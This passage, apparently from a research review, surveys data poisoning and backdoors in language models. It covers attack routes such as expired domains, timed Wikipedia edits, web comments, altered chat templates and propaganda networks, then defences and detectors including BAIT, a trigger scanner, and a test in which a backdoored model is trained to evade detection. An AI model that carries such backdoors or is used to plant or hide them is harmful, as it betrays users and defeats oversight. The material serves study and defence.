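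Ten examples is far fewer than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they modelled an attacker who adds poisoned examples to someone else's training data. A person who fine-tunes their own copy of a model controls the learning rate, the number of passes and the proportion of clean examples, so they have little reason to limit the number of poisoned ones. They can also use a common trigger, such as work on the Linux kernel. Plenty of clean kernel code exists, but the attacker trains last, so no later clean examples counteract the planted rule unless the victim tunes the model again.

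### What the attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted token | One extra token in a donor model | Transplant the donor's tokeniser onto the expected recipient |
| Chat template | A package that people download | Run the model with the supplied template and enter the trigger |
| Edited or fine-tuned checkpoint | A package that people download | Run the model on an input that contains the trigger |
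| Post-training data | Some examples, or pages that a recorded agent visits | Train a model on the resulting data |

Cost and technical skill are not much of an obstacle, so the main difficulty is probably getting people to use the altered files.

Researchers ran all of these demonstrations as tests, so they show that the attacks are feasible but not that criminals use them. Attackers do upload harmful packages, and the security company JFrog has found models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Malicious code is a different threat from a backdoor in the weights, which Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes as nearly impossible to spot by conventional scanning. Counts of detected malware are therefore a poor guide to how many packages contain a backdoor of the kinds described here.

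### Checking a package

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and altering even one byte of the file changes the hash. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the developer's original, nobody has altered it. But a volunteer's quantised copy never matches the original, because quantisation changes the weights. Users can avoid relying on the volunteer by downloading the original, checking its hash and quantising it themselves.

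Quantisation doesn't require any change to the tokeniser or chat template, so users of a compressed copy can extract both and compare them with the developer's versions. This would reveal an added token, a different merge order or an extra condition in the template. Comparing the text of the two templates is safer than comparing their output in a few test conversations, because a backdoored template's output differs only when the trigger is present. Some differences are harmless, since volunteers also fix mistakes in templates, but a person can review a few changed lines. Hugging Face could do much of this work centrally. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among the 1.8 million GGUF files, so reviewing them all once and then checking new ones looks manageable.

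Weights are harder to compare. An edit to a few neurons is easy to spot against the original if nothing else has changed, but fine-tuning or quantisation can change so many weights that the edit no longer stands out.

A digital signature confirms that the holder of a particular key approved a file, but not that the file is safe. It can mislead users if attackers control the publishing process. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how, in June 2026, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. Fogel and colleagues note that open-weight models have no equivalent guarantee for chat templates. Such a guarantee would at least let users tell whether a template came from the model's developer or from someone who repackaged it.

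All these comparisons need a trustworthy original. If the developer's own training data was poisoned, or the attacker is the original publisher, the hashes and signatures will match despite the backdoor.

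## Measurements and field reports of attacker text reaching training data

In the pretraining experiments, researchers mixed the poison into the data themselves. A real attacker has to publish something on the web and hope that a developer collects it, doesn't filter it out and trains on it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues were the first to measure how feasible this is, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They studied expired domain names and the periodic copies of Wikipedia that many datasets use.

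### Expired domains and copies of Wikipedia

Publishers of large image datasets usually release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the images, sometimes years later. If a domain name has expired by then, an attacker can buy it and supply different images. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset's images were on expired domains. The oldest datasets had the highest shares. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets, or about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M.

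The attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers tested whether replacing images is enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains for sale, then trained a model on that copy. The model gave a targeted image the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In a second test, the poisoned data made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

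Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of these datasets, logged the requests and counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the data, such as a domain with a new owner and changed images, and found only a domain squatter showing advertisements.

Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training sets use scheduled copies of the site, and an edit that is live when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Because the copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. From the speed of past reversions, they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The figure was higher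 for 22 of the 35 other languages they studied, reaching 25.3% in one, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable copying times. They made no actual edits, and expect that IP bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Since then, six of the ten image datasets have added a cryptographic hash of each image, and the most popular download program can check it. The check stops substituted images but also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper have no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in the Wikipedia copies, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the schedule.

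### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated whether an attacker could reach this much larger source by posting comments on ordinary websites. They multiplied the probabilities that a page has comments, that the comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the corpus's filters:

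$$P(\text{included})=0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in a December 2025 crawl, of which 3.4% had comments. For the second, the researchers replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with short poisoned questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and found that 71.9% survived text extraction. The third combines the pass rates of three Dolma 3 filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that were left.

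The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try $250/0.00134$, or about 186,000 pages (167,000 with the higher figure). But the attacker can skip most of those pages because they have no comments, which leaves only about 6,300 that would need one.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues count every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a separate sample, at most 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need to scan about 820,000 random pages to find enough. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments before a crawler arrived, which the researchers couldn't measure because they posted only on their own test sites.

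The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post on roughly 210,000 pages with comments. Automated posting could still do this, but the campaign would be much larger than a target of 250 documents would require.

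Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach it.

Most of the filters evaluate a whole page, so a short comment hardly changes the result. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned versions, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival.

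Advertisements were not a workable way to get attacker text into training data. An attacker can buy space on thousands of sites through an advertising network, but the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores pages without running it. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and the little text outside those frames came from the advertising platforms' own software.

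### Rewritten text and smaller languages

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how often four kinds of poison survive this rewriting. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7%. Gibberish survived in 1.2%, and text that repeated earlier instructions in 1.0%.

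Rewriting therefore removes most of the poison that has worked in the smallest amounts. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, and a backdoor needs its exact trigger to work. A biased opinion is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on exact wording. Backdoors with ordinary triggers may also be harder to remove. Hu and colleagues used a type of file path as a trigger and stated the planted rule in normal prose, which a rewriting model would have less reason to change.

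Graf and colleagues argue that lower-resource languages are more exposed because an attacker can more easily saturate their available text. They didn't measure this, and their filters keep only English text. The Wikipedia estimates offer some support, and Carlini and colleagues add that multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. But the attacker's advantage probably depends on the type of attack. If a backdoor takes a roughly fixed number of documents, targeting a lower-resource language helps the attacker little. Having less clean text should help more in an attack on facts or opinions, where clean text can contradict the poison.

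### Two opposite trends with model size

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments like these affect a model by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison favours one company or product over a rival. It comes in three formats: a chat between a user and an assistant, a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", and plain text with no labels. The table shows how many percentage points a poison rate of 0.1% added to the models' preference for the favoured side, before and after clean supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

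| Model size | Chat format, before SFT | Chat format, after SFT | Q and A, after SFT | No labels, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

After SFT, the larger models kept much less of the effect, and the unlabelled text, which is the hardest for a filter to spot, had no clear effect on the two largest. Adding more poison also made little difference to the largest model. With the chat format, it kept 2.3 points of the effect at a poison rate of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%.

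Hu and colleagues found the opposite in agents, where a planted command survived clean post-training far more often in larger models. They suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoned fine-tuning data that also found larger models more susceptible.

The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens and the same dose, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more of both, which should have helped the poison to last. At nearly equal doses, Graf and colleagues' 65-million-parameter model, with 260,000 poisoned tokens, fell from 9.5 points to 5.5 after SFT, while their 709-million-parameter model, with 280,000, fell from 11.1 to 1.5.

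The results may conflict partly because the studies covered different ranges of model size. Most of the decline in Graf and colleagues' results occurs between 65 million and 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. Both trends could be real but apply to different sizes.

Clean training also affects some planted behaviours more directly than others. Ordinary chat data includes many requests for advice or comparisons, so SFT may teach a model to answer them in a more balanced way, and a larger model may learn this better. Hu and colleagues' clean data didn't contradict the planted rule, so a larger model could learn its new task and still keep the rule. However, in 2024 Zhang and colleagues planted the same kind of biased comparison in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it survived clean post-training. Neither model size nor the type of behaviour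 can be the whole explanation.

The variety of the poison may be just as important. At the highest rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on each of its 40 poisoned texts roughly 26,000 times, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents covered thousands of topics. Training on a claim in many settings may teach a model the claim as a general fact, but a model trained repeatedly on the same 40 texts may mostly learn those texts. Variety seems the most plausible single cause, but testing it would require varying the number of distinct texts while holding everything else fixed.

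### The Pravda network and data voids

The best-known field case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited the network's influence on chatbots in March 2025. According to the audit's text in the AI Incident Database, the network had 150 domains aimed at 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has few human readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of its sites. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, had warned that the articles were probably flooding the training data of language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

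NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated them.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure questions, and for counting some answers that had flagged the story as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test on four chatbots, giving each chatbot 13 prompts four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, citing a Pravda site to support the claim.

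All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard and five written to match details found only in Pravda stories. Answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims contained no Pravda links. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

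That last step is doubtful. A campaign that floods the web should have the most influence where little else competes with it, so successful grooming would also show up first on obscure topics. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda copies everything. But copying everything also fills the voids, even if nobody was targeting them. A data void is a topic on which a search engine can find little material, and the attacker's text matters there for the same reason that a few poisoned examples matter in a sparse region of training data. Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports earlier findings that hostile states may be targeting them deliberately.

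The reply gives good reason to doubt that a third of ordinary answers on these subjects contain Russian propaganda. Its own rates are also uncertain, because the 416 answers come from only 13 prompts and nearly all the Pravda links came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. A user who asks about a well-covered event is unlikely to see a Pravda claim, but the risk is higher for a question about a supposed secret laboratory in Armenia.

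Blocking the network's domains would help only partly. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting results, because the same narratives appear on mainstream sites.

### Campaigns to poison AI crawlers

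Some opponents of AI now openly try to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a service that began in December 2025, generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can set up their sites to serve to AI crawlers. According to Red Hot Cyber, the service's supporters believe that regulation has failed and that only sabotage can stop AI. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which quotes The Register, the idea came from the October 2025 finding that a few poisoned documents can be enough. Other programs, called tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They are mainly meant to waste the crawlers' time, but the pages can also end up in training data.

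In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that three researchers read 322 documents from Poison Fountain and found errors in 68% of them, such as invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic. The team also searched Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026 and found 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites, and one independent site that used Poison Fountain had no record in the archives, so the material may be spreading less widely than the campaign's supporters hope.

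The researchers then ran samples of the output through reconstructions of the filters used to build three well-known text corpora. The table shows the share that passed. Iocaine is another tarpit.

| Type of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
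| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three filters more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the rejected text failed because it looked like technical documentation, and the same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. None of the filters checked whether the text was true. Poison Fountain's code passed even more often, getting through the filters of StarCoder2, a code model, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code from GitHub. But StarCoder2's data come from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code there.

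One Nepenthes page has definitely reached a published training corpus, FineWeb. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched two of the crawls that feed FineWeb, which contained 36 archived Nepenthes pages, and found one of them among more than 443 million documents. This matches their reconstruction, in which 3% of archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters. Poison Fountain is too recent to be in that version of FineWeb, which stops at June 2025.

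They didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown, but there are reasons to expect it to be small. In the experiment that inspired Poison Fountain, every poisoned document taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain generates different mistakes on every request, so they act more like noise. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, whereas a tiny amount of targeted poison can be enough to cause a chosen error. The campaign would probably have to be very large to make models noticeably worse at programming, for example. It also seems to depend on a few people, since the service's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum.

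### Telling training from live search

Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so a false claim can reach users without entering the training data. News coverage often confuses the two routes. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard on the network's infiltration of "retrieved data". The Decoder defines LLM grooming as manipulation of training data, while Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, now defines it by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

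Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot got attacker text from its training data or from live search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes someone who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, they must have found it through live search, because developers don't collect a page, train a model on it and release the model in a day. The same reasoning applies to part of the NewsGuard audit, which included false stories from as late as February 2025, only weeks before the results appeared. A link to a Pravda page is also a sign of search, since a model usually needs to look up a recent page to cite it correctly.

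An answer without links about an older story could come from either training data or a web search. Outsiders who test a chatbot through its website often can't tell whether it searched, and they don't have its training data. They also can't compare it with an otherwise identical model that never saw the propaganda, as the training experiments do. Alyukov and colleagues tested the ordinary web versions because they wanted to see what users see. That is sensible for measuring exposure, but it doesn't show whether an answer came from training data or search.

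*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), came closest to isolating the effect of training. Researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model without web search or chat training. Given the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The completion is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, perhaps from copies on other sites. It doesn't show that the model would present the claim as true when asked, because a model can memorise an article and still describe its claim as false.

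A failure to complete a text is harder to interpret. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, but Llama couldn't reproduce any of the articles tested. DFRLab concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model trains on a page. That is true, but the test doesn't prove it, since a model can learn from a page that appeared once or twice in its training data without being able to reproduce it. The case of Glassbridge, a Chinese network, is clearer. Its articles loaded their text with code that Common Crawl doesn't run, and the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases on the network's sites didn't depend on such code, and Llama reproduced one almost word for word.

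DFRLab couldn't run the test on Pravda itself, because most of the network's articles are newer than Llama 3.1's training data, which end in December 2023. It found that the number of articles from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so all 40,000 articles would make up only 0.002% of a single release. Their share could be far higher on a topic that few others write about. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models and cites the 250-document result in support. However, that experiment planted a triggered backdoor, while Pravda's articles have no trigger and often compete with accurate reporting.

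The articles can also reach a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia cites Pravda sites, so developers who block those sites would still collect Wikipedia articles that draw on them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose training data exclude domains under EU sanctions, including Pravda's.

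## Trials of defences and testing methods

The developers of TildeOpen excluded known propaganda domains, which is a defence based on provenance. It requires a record of each document's source but no judgement of its content. Natanzi and Tang also list dataset signing, which lets a buyer check that nobody has altered a dataset since its supplier signed it. These measures suit purchased data, where a known supplier is responsible for every example. They offer little protection against an attacker's comment on a respectable website, because the page's address is genuine and the attacker wrote only a few of its words. A developer who trains on web text must therefore also filter by content.

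### How much poison a filter must remove

Suppose that $n$ poisoned documents arrive and $k$ are enough for the attack to work. A filter must leave fewer than $k$, so its recall $r$, the share of the poison it removes, must satisfy

$$r>1-\frac{k}{n}$$

If 5,000 poisoned documents reach the filter and 250 are enough for the attack to succeed, the filter must remove more than 95% of them. A filter that removes 90% leaves 500, twice what the attacker needs. The attacker can also publish more documents, and with 25,000 the filter must remove more than 99%.

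The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the attack. Souly and colleagues needed 250 to make a model produce gibberish, whereas Hu and colleagues' largest agent hardly ever ran the planted command after training on 2,500. Removing half of 5,000 poisoned documents would therefore probably have been enough to defend against that backdoor.

Combining filters helps if they miss different documents. If two filters each remove 80% of the poisoned documents and their misses are independent, together they remove 96%, leaving 200 out of 5,000. But if both detect only unnatural language, they will miss the same fluent documents, and the second will add little.

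Filters with high recall also delete clean text. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly deletes 1% loses 10 million good documents to catch fewer than 5,000 bad ones. These losses are unlikely to be spread evenly. C4's blocklist, for example, removed a much larger share of the documents classified as African American Language than of documents in general. A filter that deletes whatever looks unusual will further reduce coverage where the data is already sparse, which makes those regions easier to attack in other ways.

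In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) tested a filter for image collections. A pretrained network called ImageBind turns each image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses those numbers to decide whether the image is poisoned. They built twenty versions, using four types of classifier and between 10% and 50% of the data for training, and evaluated them on 176,200 images from three datasets with three kinds of attack. A support vector machine did best, both on images like those in its training data and on images from other sources.

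The filter learns from examples of each attack, and Gupta and Passerone's design handles a new attack by adding another detector, so someone must first know what the new attack looks like. An image detector should also be of little use against an unaltered photograph with a misleading caption, the kind of poison that Carlini and colleagues placed in their copy of LAION-400M.

Automatic curation doesn't remove the need for such checks. The pipeline for the image model DINOv2 starts from trusted pictures and picks 142 million similar ones from 1.2 billion on the web, but a picture's similarity to a trusted one doesn't show who supplied it.

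### Adding data for thin groups

Collecting more genuine examples of a rare group makes it harder for false labels to outnumber true ones. If a group has 20 genuine examples and an attacker adds 40 mislabelled ones, two-thirds of its labels are false. Adding another 380 genuine examples reduces the false share to 9%. The same 380 examples would do almost nothing against a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger.

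Developers who can't collect more data sometimes increase the weight of the examples they have. If each of the 60 examples in the unrepaired group counts 50 times, the 40 poisoned ones have the same weight as 2,000 unweighted examples. The poisoned share of the group stays the same, but those examples have much more influence on the model as a whole. Repeating a text probably teaches a model less than showing it the same number of different texts, so the effect may be smaller. A developer should still check where a rare group's data came from before giving it extra weight.

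Results from Alloula and colleagues and from Ceccon and colleagues suggest that rebalancing training data doesn't reliably improve accuracy, so developers need to test its effect on each group instead of aiming for equal numbers.

### Certified defence by partition and vote

A certified defence guarantees that a given number of poisoned examples can't change a prediction, whatever those examples contain. One method splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi developed a version for deep networks called deep partition aggregation. It uses a hash of each example to assign it to a part, so an added example can affect only one model.

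Suppose that $n_A$ models vote for the winning answer on some input and $n_B$ vote for the runner-up. At worst, one poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If we count a tie as a success for the attacker, the prediction is safe against up to

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added examples. With 1,000 models, of which 620 vote for one answer and 300 for the next, $\rho$ is 159. After 159 switched votes the count would be 461 to 459, and one more would produce a tie. The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, because the argument doesn't depend on what the input contains.

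Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Their defence takes a vote among models that each train on a small part of the data, so on a harder task the models are less accurate and the votes are closer.

An ordinary pretraining run produces one model with one vote. The formula then gives $(1-0-1)/2=0$, so the guarantee covers no poisoned documents. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires a gap of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models to give the same answer. Each model would be trained on about 0.2% of the data, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer one question.

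The vote would also discard rare knowledge, because a fact that appears in a single document reaches only one model and the other 500 outvote it. This is an example of the conflict Feldman describes between resisting poison and memorising rare examples, since the rule that limits a poisoned document to one vote also limits a genuine one. In generated text, each token is a separate vote with its own gap, so the guarantee for the whole reply is only as strong as the guarantee for the closest vote.

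The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one document is enough to compromise a model. If each of the 501 models needed 250, an attacker who couldn't choose where the documents went would have to add roughly 125,000. That figure is an extrapolation from Souly and colleagues' experiments, not a guarantee. Partition and vote looks more practical for small classifiers, such as toxicity filters, where a developer has enough compute to train hundreds of models.

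### Early methods for inspecting models

The first widely used detectors, from 2018, examined how a model represents its own training examples. The spectral method takes all the examples with one label, subtracts their average representation $\bar h$ and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender deletes the highest-scoring ones and retrains. This works when poisoned examples differ from clean ones mainly because of the trigger. Activation clustering, from the same year, sorts each label's representations into groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious.

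Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that both methods need the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have. Genuine data from a minority group can also form a small, distinct cluster, and deleting it would leave the model with even less coverage of that group.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a long programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models without access to the training data, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison, but it is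 much less effective on large ones. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The teams also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that models had learned from ordinary data, similar to those Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models. Detecting one reveals a real weakness but is not evidence of an attack. Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved problem, because the possible inputs are too many to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

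### Reconstructing responses and triggers in language models

The output of a language model is as hard to search as the input. A seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about $3\times10^{31}$ sequences. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, reduces the search by using a side effect of training. A backdoored model has learned the attacker's response as a fixed sequence, so once the first token is in place, the model tends to predict the rest in order, whatever the prompt was.

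BAIT checks a language model for backdoors by appending each vocabulary entry to 20 ordinary prompts, following the most likely continuation and averaging its probability over the prompts. It reports a backdoor if any average exceeds 0.9. For four recent types of attack, the poisoned models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, and their clean counterparts scored between 0.23 and 0.57.

In tests on 122 open models in eight groups, BAIT detected backdoors with a mean precision of 0.979 and a mean recall of 0.988. The group results imply one false alarm and one missed backdoor. BAIT's area under the ROC curve was 0.98, while five older search methods, adapted for the purpose, averaged about 0.61, slightly better than guessing (0.5). Scanning time grows with the vocabulary, from about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 entries to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. BAIT needs only the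 model's output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also test it on three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and it flagged all three.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner, which looks for the trigger. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
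2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks short pieces of those strings. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable, changes it from the normal output, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase (88%), with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six other models that wrote insecure code when the trigger was present. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

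Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models, where its detection rate fell to between 43% and 92%, depending on the model family. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so the comparison is approximate. ICLScan, which requires advance knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, had a detection rate between zero and two-thirds. Each team reports the best results for its own method, on models it had mostly poisoned itself, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

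Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. If 10 of 10,000 models in a repository had a backdoor, a scanner with 88% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 109 alarms, of which about nine would be real.

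The scanner's first step relies on the model leaking poisoned data that it has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models learned their backdoors during fine-tuning, where the poison is a substantial part of a small dataset. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens has probably memorised them less well. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the model's weights and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

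A search for triggers can also start from special tokens. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) feeds special and added tokens directly to the model by ID number. In a development set of 22 model files, this recovered planted behaviour that ordinary probing had missed in a Phi-4 model and a Llama 3.1 model. The set is small, but the result suggests that a list of rare tokens from a vocabulary audit would help in searching for triggers.

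Defenders can also look for backdoors while the model runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state have detected imminent misbehaviour in experimental models with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy for a detector that compares a model's answers with expected ones. It had no false positives, so all its errors were missed triggers. The detector was tested on only one backdoored model.

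### When the trigger is ordinary text

A backdoor trigger can be ordinary text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a year mentioned in the system prompt. Several parts of the detection methods fail against such triggers. A filter for odd language won't flag them in the training data, and the scanner's list of recurring strings fills up with common phrases. Changing the topic or date of a prompt also changes a clean model's answer, so a change in output is no longer good evidence of a backdoor. If the backdoor's effect is a slant or a flaw that varies with the question, BAIT also has no fixed response to reconstruct.

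Haselhorst and colleagues tested for the leak that Microsoft's scanner depends on, using a backdoor triggered by an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was relevant. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the harmful action and only has to find the trigger. Their methods could reconstruct triggers defined by meaning in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

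Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector uses the gap in coverage that hides a backdoor. They fine-tune a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the models still differ. Prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to score highly, so a person reading the top of the list can work out what the trigger might be.

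The size of the signal varied greatly between backdoors. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless ones, and near misses scored 3.7. Another backdoor activated only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Its trigger prompts scored 7.0, against 3.7 for near misses. When the researchers trained a backdoored model to imitate the clean one and so escape detection, they couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

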